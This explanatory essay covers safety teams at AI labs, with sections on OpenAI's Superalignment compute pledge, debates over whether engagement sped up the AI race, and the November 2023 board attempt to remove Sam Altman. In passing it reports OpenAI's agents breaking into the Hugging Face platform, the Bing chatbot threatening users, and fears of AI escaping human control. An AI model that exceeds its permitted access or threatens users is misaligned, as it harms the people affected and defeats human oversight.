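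DeepMind held back products like Gemini for about as long as Google's lead seemed safe. After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023, its researchers went to work on Gemini. Google never opened Sparrow, DeepMind's earlier chatbot, to the public.

### The Superalignment promise

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made its most expensive promise to safety staff when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was a much better test of staff influence than a review panel, because the chips were worth a great deal and every other team wanted them.

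Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said it had received one to two per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Team members believed that OpenAI was saving its best hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Mowshowitz, who reproduces these claims, considers the promise valuable and "massively broken". Fortune had reported in May 2024, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

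OpenAI had worded the promise loosely. It offered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and its total was growing fast. If the total grew fourfold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would equal 5 per cent of the total after one year and little more than 1 per cent after two. But the team lasted only about ten months, and growth at that rate would have cut its share to roughly 6 per cent by then, so growth alone does not explain the figure that team members gave. OpenAI may have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but Murati's reported answer to Leike suggests otherwise.

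Leike told the investigation that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If that was its main purpose, it worked, because researchers who might have gone to Anthropic joined OpenAI or stayed there.

At first the team had an unusually powerful sponsor in Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a director. He lost his board seat because of the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023. After that, nobody with comparable power at OpenAI had a personal stake in making the company keep its commitments to the team.

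Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch. Leike wrote that week that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved their team within days and moved its remaining members into other research groups, a change it described as integrating safety more deeply into its research.

### The end of the AGI Readiness team

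Brundage, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, stayed at OpenAI until October 2024. By then he was its senior adviser on AGI readiness, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team as he left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he wanted to publish with fewer constraints.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified for Musk in May 2026. She told the jury that the team had studied the risks of AGI, especially the danger that a few companies would control most of the advanced AI. During her years at OpenAI, she had seen it turn from research towards products. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. OpenAI offered team members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that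 would let her continue the work. She said OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

In the exchange that The Mendocino Voice describes, OpenAI's lawyer did not try to show that another team had taken over the work. He asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman gave the company's answer a few days later, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

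People at OpenAI disagreed about what its mission required. On one view, OpenAI had to build AGI itself for the world to benefit, so raising money came first and a small policy team was dispensable. On the other, its task was to make sure that AGI went well, whoever built it, so the Readiness team was serving the mission more directly than the people selling ChatGPT. The Charter supports both readings, since it committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge and also to helping a rival. OpenAI has since said that its mission did not change and that it continues to invest in safety.

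### When managers listened

The cost of a safety request seems to have been a better predictor of whether a lab agreed to it than the strength of the safety argument. Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI no sales. Red-teaming GPT-4 took time, but it also improved the product, since customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts, and gave the company something to show regulators. The Superalignment team's computing power had no comparable commercial benefit. This pattern should lower estimates of how much the safety staff achieved, because a company may well adopt cheap measures that make it look good even without such staff.

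Powerful sponsors also mattered, but they did not stay. Amodei had been in a position to shape the GPT-2 release, and Sutskever to obtain the Superalignment promise, but both had left OpenAI within four years of Anthropic's launch. Safety staff had no vote or contract to rely on once a sponsor left. When a competitor or a launch date put pressure on the lab, they had to persuade whoever remained, usually within days.

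Staff without a sponsor can still organise, and have done so more often recently. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Around the start of October that year, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. They denied leaking information to the press.

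OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A company with dangerous technology needs such policies, and the three may have broken them, though they say they were following the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Outside investigators depend on employees like him, who need to know in advance what they may share.

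## Did engagement with the labs reduce the danger or speed up the race?

Safety staff won concessions that were easy for the labs to make, but failed to win most of the difficult ones. From 2015 onwards, critics made the more basic objection that worried people were giving money, talent and goodwill to the technology they feared. People inside the labs answered them, often in public. Later events have supported the critics on competition, because a strong rival did make Google move faster. They have also supported the defenders on what to study, because the alarming systems came out of ordinary machine learning. Whether engagement did more good than harm depends mainly on how likely an insider was to change a decisive choice, and neither side had good evidence about that.

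### Dr Good and Dr Amoral

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which asks readers to imagine two developers. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control and will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr Amoral wins any fair race, and the best hope is that all the talented researchers join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr Amoral can download them and switch on the AI before the tests are finished.

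OpenAI's founders wanted openness because they feared that one company might use AI to dominate everyone else. Alexander thought that governments could probably handle an ordinary monopoly, and that a bad ruler was a much smaller danger than an AI that nobody controlled. The disagreement depended on how fast AI would improve. If it improves slowly, many people will have roughly equal systems that can keep one another in check. In a "hard takeoff", a program goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human in about a month, so giving everyone a copy achieves nothing because nobody has time to use it.

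OpenAI's leaders privately accepted much of this within weeks, and the company later kept its most advanced models secret. Alexander's worst case looks less likely now, since AI has improved over years rather than in a month. Secrecy at one lab also didn't stop others from releasing their models. In a later post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he noted that the best downloadable models now come from China. The race of 2023 began between companies that were keeping their designs secret, so openness can't have been its main cause.

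### Did OpenAI start a race?

Ben Hoffman, another blogger, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that competition itself increased the danger. In his view, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, but a credible rival took away that option. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so when one seems to hurry, the other has a reason to skip its own checks and get there first.

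Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, replied under the post in a personal capacity. He agreed that an extra group makes coordination harder, but thought Hoffman had overstated the effect and that a well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to help as to harm. He asked whether Hoffman, in Elon Musk's position and believing that Google was likely to act destructively, would really have stayed out and hoped for the best.

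Other readers doubted that there had been a two-lab race in the first place. Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Google Brain all had research groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber, one of these readers, argued that DeepMind had done far more to start a race when AlphaGo beat a Korean champion at Go, a game that matters enormously in East Asia.

Later events fit Hoffman's prediction better than they fit most forecasts from that period. Google held back its chatbots until OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular, then rushed out Bard. Another competitor might have prompted Google to do this if OpenAI had not, but OpenAI was the one Hoffman had named.

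This counts against OpenAI's founders more than its later funders. Open Philanthropy's grant helped the lab for a couple of years, but the lab would probably have survived without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced DeepMind to its first major investor, has directed his anger at OpenAI's founding. He thinks it wrecked an early spirit of cooperation by starting a quarrel over who should own AI.

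### Respectability and recruits

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was on the path to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing attention away from the real problem. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than its recent grants to MIRI, Nick Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley centre combined. Hoffman expected talented people who had heard about AI risk to find OpenAI first and work on making AI more capable while believing they were making it safe.

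Sarah Constantin, commenting on the post, thought the idea that safety was a branch of machine learning was dangerously convenient, because it let researchers move into safety and back again without hurting their careers. She expected the real problem to need entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

Defenders saw the same respectability as a benefit, and Open Philanthropy had listed it among its reasons for the grant. Jeffrey Ladish, another commenter, argued that whoever built AGI would have to take safety research seriously, and that MIRI could not make that happen because AI researchers give credit to people who advance AI. Hoffman answered that researchers might merely learn to use the word "safety", for example by applying it to wide access to AI.

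Defenders of engagement were right about the science. The systems that frightened people in 2023 were large neural networks, and safety researchers who had spent the preceding years waiting for new mathematics would have had little to offer. Hoffman was probably wrong about which labs mattered, while Open Philanthropy forecast this well. But his mistake does not justify the grant, because his warning about a race applied in exactly the case where OpenAI became important.

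The charity 80,000 Hours sent many people towards this work. Its introduction to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* credits such arguments with moving millions of dollars and many careers. Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of the field but wanted people to examine the arguments much more closely before urging anyone to switch careers. Advice about jobs at the labs rested on the claims that the work taught skills useful for safety and that people who cared about safety would make safer choices from inside. By 2023 the charity's advice had become guarded, saying that a job at a leading lab might be the best option for some of its readers and that some roles could do serious harm.

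The labs gained research work by hiring researchers who worried about AI. Outsiders can't easily see how much influence those researchers gained.

Hoffman (2017) pressed this point in a second essay, *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He argued that Open Philanthropy had earned trust by recommending charities, counted that trust as an achievement without checking how many lives the charities had saved, and was now using it to gain a say over a lab. In his view, anyone who buys control claims to have better judgement than the people already in charge, and he wanted to see a record that justified the claim. He also asked why the foundation had not bought a seat for Bostrom, Yudkowsky or the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell.

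Holden Karnofsky had an answer to this kind of criticism, though he was not speaking about Hoffman. Open Philanthropy (2017) published the transcript of a New York event that May, where he described a style of giving that relies on a network of trusted people. He said that some good projects make no sense to outsiders, and that nobody can write a quick and convincing case for them on the internet. This fairly describes many successful bets, but also many bad ones, which is why Hoffman wanted audits. Hoffman conceded that insiders might know things they could not easily explain, but the foundation's page on the grant still doesn't report whether the board seat changed anything.

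### Did RLHF make chatbots sellable?

Critics could make a stronger case from RLHF than from the grant. If RLHF was what made ChatGPT work, then the safety field's most successful technique had helped set off the rush of 2023.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in how such training might fail. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would study its failures. Debate and other schemes for supervising stronger systems use the same techniques. He also thought that a safety field that avoided everything useful would never learn to put its ideas into practice.

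He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these figures wild guesses, though they are consistent with each other, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

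Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the same work soon, because the only other lab he knew of that had built such a system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

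Habryka had overlooked DeepMind. Its researchers had trained the Sparrow chatbot with human preferences and described it two months before ChatGPT's release. But this example partly supports him, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had already run something close to the right experiment. It had trained one version of its model on examples of good answers and a later version with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT had spread because anyone could easily use it and the public had not noticed how good the models had become. He believed that training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. Others disagreed based on their own experience. One had tried the earlier version several times, found its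 dialogue unimpressive, and noticed a clear improvement on the day ChatGPT came out.

Habryka then took up another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot without RLHF. If so, the chatbot's threats to users showed how a chatbot behaved without the technique. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he called such a product "economically unviable". The inference is weak because it depends on a guess about the training, and the Bing chatbot ran on a different and more powerful model, so RLHF was not the only difference.

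Habryka and Christiano were closer than they had sounded once they compared figures. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, so his figure of 10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Both estimates cover the whole effect of ChatGPT's release, and RLHF accounts for only part of that.

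Another commenter argued that the safety researchers had achieved nothing if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, and had sped up AI if not. Christiano answered that most scientific contributions consist of doing something sooner, and that one has to compare the sizes of the good and bad effects. That is right, but it means that the products also came sooner. He also conceded that researchers could have waited, because the methods he had hoped to build on top of RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. And he thought there was a better argument that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train large language models at all than by working on RLHF.

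RLHF has since become a standard part of training the leading chatbots. This supports both Habryka's view that it matters commercially and Christiano's view that companies had strong reasons to adopt it with or without him.

### Did closeness silence the critics?

In 2017, Hoffman noticed that many people would defend OpenAI on somebody else's behalf, but he could find nobody who personally thought the original plan was a good idea. He found it strange that so few of them complained in public. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) described a "quasi-taboo" that had lasted for years, in which people who believed AI might kill everyone would happily discuss designing a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed the idea of trying to slow AI down.

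One reason people gave Grace for not pressing for slower progress was that lab researchers were friends of the safety community, so pressing would count as "defecting" against them. Grace thought this had the morality backwards, because nobody has a right to endanger the world, and others need not politely go along with it. When one side keeps building and the other keeps quiet, she argued, the arrangement reflects who has the power and should not be called cooperation.

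Four months earlier, Alexander (2022) had argued for staying on good terms with the labs. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties, and said that AI safety worked like that. He then listed what safety researchers would lose by opposing the labs. The companies paid for good safety teams, let them use the latest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Ordinary AI researchers, whom the field needed to recruit, might come to see AI safety the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the argument for breaking the alliance "pretty slim".

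OpenAI's best-known early critic had therefore become a defender of the alliance. He had not changed his mind about the danger, and still thought that founding OpenAI had probably started a race. But seven years later, the labs had something to offer that they could also withdraw. His shift is what one would expect if closeness to the labs softens criticism, but also if he was making the best of a situation he had warned against.

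There was plenty of open criticism of the labs, and donors read it. The Future of Life Institute reprinted Alexander's attack on OpenAI in the week of the launch, although Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, had given it 10 million dollars that year. Open Philanthropy listed the same essay among the sources for its grant. Grace thanked Jaan Tallinn and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for discussion or encouragement. But there was hardly any campaign to slow AI down before 2022.

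Closeness may not explain that gap. In *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a writer who had earlier called for slowing AI recalled that most people had thought it impossible or undesirable, partly for good reasons and partly for reasons that now seem foolish. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, compared safety researchers to environmentalists who work on cleaner coal and safer pipelines. Such people mix with the industry because they accept that the fuel has a future. On this view, the friendships grew out of a belief the two groups already shared.

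Stronger evidence of silencing appeared in May 2024, but it concerned employees. Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or they would lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. No comparable evidence has emerged about donors, but people who hoped that safety staff would raise the alarm after leaving had not accounted for this contract.

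### Would worse people have built it?

The final argument for engagement was that somebody would build AGI regardless. Alexander argued that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, dates he said he had made up. He thought OpenAI would at least try whatever half-finished safety methods existed by then.

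Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If he was right, putting careful people in charge of one lab would achieve very little, and so would persuading that lab to stop.

Grace questioned whether the labs were in the kind of race this argument assumes. In her simple two-player game, a player loses one unit by building AI and takes ten units from the other by building alone. If anyone builds, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses ten units. When that chance is 50 per cent, the average results for one player are as follows.

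| | The other player builds | The other player holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **This player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **This player holds off** | −10 | 0 |

With the payoffs in Grace's model, building is the better choice whatever the other player does when the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent, and holding off is better when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each player's best move is to do what it expects the other to do, and both are best off if both hold off. Grace stresses that the units are invented, but the model shows that "they will build it anyway" justifies racing only under some assumptions. Under others, a player gains more by talking to the rival than by speeding up.

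She also built a model in which half of one lab's safety work helps its rival. In one example the rival spends nothing on safety, and the best course is still for the first lab to spend everything on safety and lose the race. This favours publishing safety research over trying to win, and RLHF did spread quickly from lab to lab.

Grace was "particularly skeptical" that having a caring person present helps, since the feelings of whoever switches on a powerful AI hardly matter if it will pursue goals of its own. But she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try", and she guessed that persuading the ten most important lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. Donors had first engaged with the labs for similar reasons.

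The best later evidence for defenders of engagement comes from 2026, when Anthropic kept its limits on military use under heavy government pressure and Google signed a contract without binding limits. So who runs a lab can matter. But OpenAI, whose founders were also worried about AI's dangers, released GPT-4 without the extra delay that its own forecasters thought would help.

### The trade-off in four numbers

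Most of this argument fits into one inequality. Engagement reduces the danger overall if

*p* × *r* > *t* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance that engagement changes a decisive choice, compared with somebody else holding the same job or seat, and *r* is the risk of catastrophe that the changed choice removes. The harm depends on *t*, which is how much sooner engagement brings dangerous AI, and *v*, which is the risk that one more year of preparation would remove.

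Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 5 per cent, *r* is 4 percentage points and *v* is 1 percentage point a year. The benefit is 5 per cent of 4 points, or 0.2 points. Bringing AI forward by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, cancels this benefit. The table compares several values of *t*. The first three come from Christiano and Habryka, and the last is also invented.

| Time lost | What it refers to | Cost in points | Benefit in points | Result |
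|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Christiano's own work, 2017 to 2020 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Less danger |
| 4 weeks | Releasing ChatGPT, Christiano's upper figure | 0.08 | 0.2 | Less danger |
| 16 weeks | Releasing ChatGPT, Habryka's upper figure | 0.31 | 0.2 | More danger |
| 1 year | Founding OpenAI | 1.0 | 0.2 | More danger |

On these numbers, the answer depends on the disputed number of weeks lost, but a change in *p* can reverse the result in every row. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the benefit falls to 0.02 points and outweighs only Christiano's four days. If *p* is 30 per cent, the benefit rises to 1.2 points and outweighs even the loss of a year. Christiano and Habryka focused on *t*, while Open Philanthropy based its case for the grant on *p* but never gave a figure for it.

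People also disagreed about *v*. Grace pointed out that a year's delay gives eight billion people another year, in which public opinion or relations between countries might shift. Christiano thought an early week was worth little, because hardly anyone was working on the problem in 2018 and most useful safety work needs systems close to the dangerous ones. He added that delay might lead to a faster, more abrupt catch-up later. If he is right and *v* was only a quarter of a point a year, the break-even point in the example moves from ten weeks to about forty.

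*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the alignment company Conjecture, argued that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up AI. In terms of the inequality, the time lost is fairly certain while the decisive choice is only hoped for, so the left side should exceed the right by a wide margin. There is good reason for that caution, because an insider can also make things worse, for example by reassuring staff or regulators about a dangerous system, which makes *r* negative.

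No later event can show what would have happened without engagement. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbots private for years, or Facebook might have released one in 2023. The answer also depends on what counts as engagement. Someone considering one job at a lab could accept Christiano's estimate of a few days and take the job, while believing that founding OpenAI had been a serious mistake. And until November 2023 nobody had used the strongest power gained through engagement, so there was no record from which to estimate *p*.

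## Why did the OpenAI board fail to remove Sam Altman?

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and no court or regulator overruled them. They reversed the decision because they could not hold the company together without him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to employ them, and Ilya Sutskever, the director who had started the effort to remove Altman, changed sides. In the five days before Altman's reinstatement, the directors never gave the public or the staff a concrete example of what he had done wrong. Testimony and exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit have since corrected several stories that spread at the time.

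### A co-founder approaches the independent directors

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said under oath in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had not planned it, because it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After three directors left in 2023, he and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, held four of the six seats. Sutskever's later court testimony suggests a more deliberate effort. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board.

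Toner also traces the dismissal to Sutskever approaching her. She testified that he asked to talk and told her he had serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and colleagues. They were unlikely allies, because Sutskever had disapproved of an article Toner published in October 2023. He remembered it chiefly for praising Anthropic, which he thought "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point had supported it. Within weeks he was presenting the case against Altman to her and the other two independent directors.

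Most of Sutskever's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already put her complaints to Altman in a document dated 30 September 2022, quoted at length in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, that OpenAI's most cited goal was 100 million dollars in revenue, and that in Altman's view it did not matter how the company got there. In her deposition she stood by the document and described her concerns as "completely management related". Khaleej Times reported that she also accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

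The independent directors were already worried, partly because they had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Toner testified that Sutskever and Murati had added significantly to those worries.

### What the memos contained

After several conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting material. He thinks it was D'Angelo who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chairman of its board. The dossier came to about 70 pages, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

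Sutskever sent the memos only to the independent directors, in self-deleting emails. He feared a leak and believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The memo on Altman began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. It alleged that Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. It also included Murati's claim that Altman had misreported legal advice so that the GPT-4 Turbo model could skip its safety review.

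Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed that Sutskever had checked little of this. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman whether the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, or ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported, what that advice had been. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested people the directors could talk to, including the research managers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

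Sutskever told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His mistake does not make the allegations false. Murati repeated the claim about GPT-4 Turbo under oath, and Toner had herself caught a similar misstatement about GPT-4. But when the directors dismissed Altman, their case depended heavily on Murati, and they had not found out whether she would defend it in front of her colleagues.

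The directors had good reason to fear that Altman would hear of a wide inquiry within hours, but they could have tried a narrower one. Boards regularly evaluate chief executives, so they could have asked an outside lawyer to interview a dozen senior people as part of an evaluation, without mentioning dismissal. This would have taken weeks and might still have alerted Altman, but it would have given them several witnesses instead of one, and a record of Altman's answers.

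### Friday, 17 November

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November, according to Field, although early accounts dated the decision to the next day. They told him on a video call around noon on 17 November, minutes before the news became public. Brockman learned soon afterwards that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. He resigned within hours, as did Pachocki and two other senior researchers.

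OpenAI's public announcement (2023) followed what it called a "deliberative review process". The directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work, but they gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and expected "a seamless transition".

The following days went as follows.

| Day | The directors | Other people |
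|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Dismissed Altman and appointed Murati | Brockman and three researchers resigned |
| Saturday 18 | Discussed bringing Altman back | Investors pressed for his return |
| Sunday 19 | Negotiated with Altman, then appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch | Murati tried to rehire Altman |
| Monday 20 | Still backed Shear | Microsoft hired Altman; most staff signed a letter; Sutskever changed sides |
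| Tuesday 21 | Agreed to Altman's return and a new board | Altman accepted an outside review |

Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. The other directors seem to have expected the same, since they had prepared a successor and a press release but no answer for worried employees who asked what Altman had done.

### The missing explanation

The directors reportedly kept quiet about their reasons on their lawyers' advice. This is plausible because an employer who publicly accuses someone of specific lies risks a lawsuit. Examples from the memos would also have exposed Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge. Managers then told staff in an internal memo that malfeasance was not the reason for the firing, which ruled out the simplest explanation without providing another.

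In a second statement on Sunday, the directors said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they again gave no example of it. They said that dismissing him was "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission.

The directors could have given examples from their own experience with little legal risk. They could have written that they learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, and that nobody had told them Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman could have explained both, but he could hardly have denied them. Toner gave these examples in a 2024 podcast, too late to affect the outcome. A single page on the day of the firing would probably not have persuaded most of the staff, but it would have given the undecided something to discuss besides whether the board had staged a coup.

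### Murati's change of position

Murati was the person best placed to explain the board's decision. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it, but that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make the decision look legitimate, and was waiting to see how events would turn out. Toner thought Murati did not realize that her own support would have made the decision legitimate.

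Murati's texts give a different impression of the weekend. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, starting on Sunday evening, and she told him the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". She hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". In her deposition, she said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a process people could trust, Robertson and colleagues reported.

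She could, without contradiction, believe that Altman had deceived her and still prefer keeping him to letting the company collapse. But before appointing her, the directors should have asked whether she would tell the staff herself what she had told the board. A refusal would have shown them that they were not ready to act. Instead, she and the directors each waited for the other to justify his removal.

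The directors also weakened their position by negotiating about Altman's return. On Saturday they agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, then missed the deadline. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were convinced he could not be chief executive. Staff and investors could reasonably conclude that more pressure would work.

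### The letter and the share sale

On Monday, Murati's was the first signature on a letter in which employees threatened to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. They wrote that the directors' conduct had "undermined our mission and company", and they objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days. The usual count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97 per cent. Field gives more than 750, probably because more people signed later in the day.

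The number of employees who signed the letter threatening to leave is better evidence that they feared for the company than that they trusted Altman. Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who had supplied most of the case against him, both signed. Hundreds of employees were posting hearts and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so anyone who stayed silent was easy to spot. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Signing also carried little risk once most others had signed, because nobody would have to leave if the directors gave way.

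Employees also stood to lose money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars. At that price, a 0.01 per cent stake was worth 8.6 million dollars on paper. The sale stalled when the directors dismissed Altman and went ahead after he returned. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his own equity at the time, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth.

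Many employees must have felt both loyalty to Altman and a wish to protect the sale, and nobody can separate the two motives. The directors could have waited until the sale closed, when staff would have had their cash and less to lose from a dispute. The delay would also have allowed time for the interviews that never took place. But waiting risked a leak or the arrival of a new director friendly to Altman, and either could have lost the directors their majority. Instead of waiting, they could have called Thrive before announcing the dismissal and told staff the same day whatever they had learned about the sale.

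### Microsoft's offer

The letter was a serious threat because Microsoft had given the staff somewhere to go. Microsoft had received little warning of the dismissal, but on Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and he offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. People who resign together usually have to find investors, computers and a new employer, but OpenAI's staff could keep working with the same colleagues and leader, on the same machines.

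Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire OpenAI's people only as a fallback. Altman's message to staff on his return supports the claim about hiring, since he thanked Microsoft for being "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". But Nadella did get involved. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that an arrangement D'Angelo was proposing "doesn't work".

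At a meeting that weekend, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI.

Toner's answer shocked people, but the Charter supported it. OpenAI owed its duty to humanity, and a charity might do better to lose a company that had become dangerous. But this argument works only if destroying the company slows or improves what its people do next. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, and under its offer it would have had most of the researchers too. They would have continued the same work for an employer with no charter and no nonprofit board, so the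 directors could no longer protect the mission by letting OpenAI collapse. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he said that at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

The directors could not have ended OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft in a week, because OpenAI had no other supplier of computing on that scale. But they could have told Nadella privately, an hour or two before the announcement, what they had found and who would run the company. They presumably did not because he might have warned Altman, but an hour's warning would have given Altman little time to act. Microsoft's products also depended on OpenAI's survival, so Nadella had a reason to listen to a credible plan for running it without Altman.

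### The approach to Anthropic

The directors had no permanent successor ready either. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down before Shear accepted.

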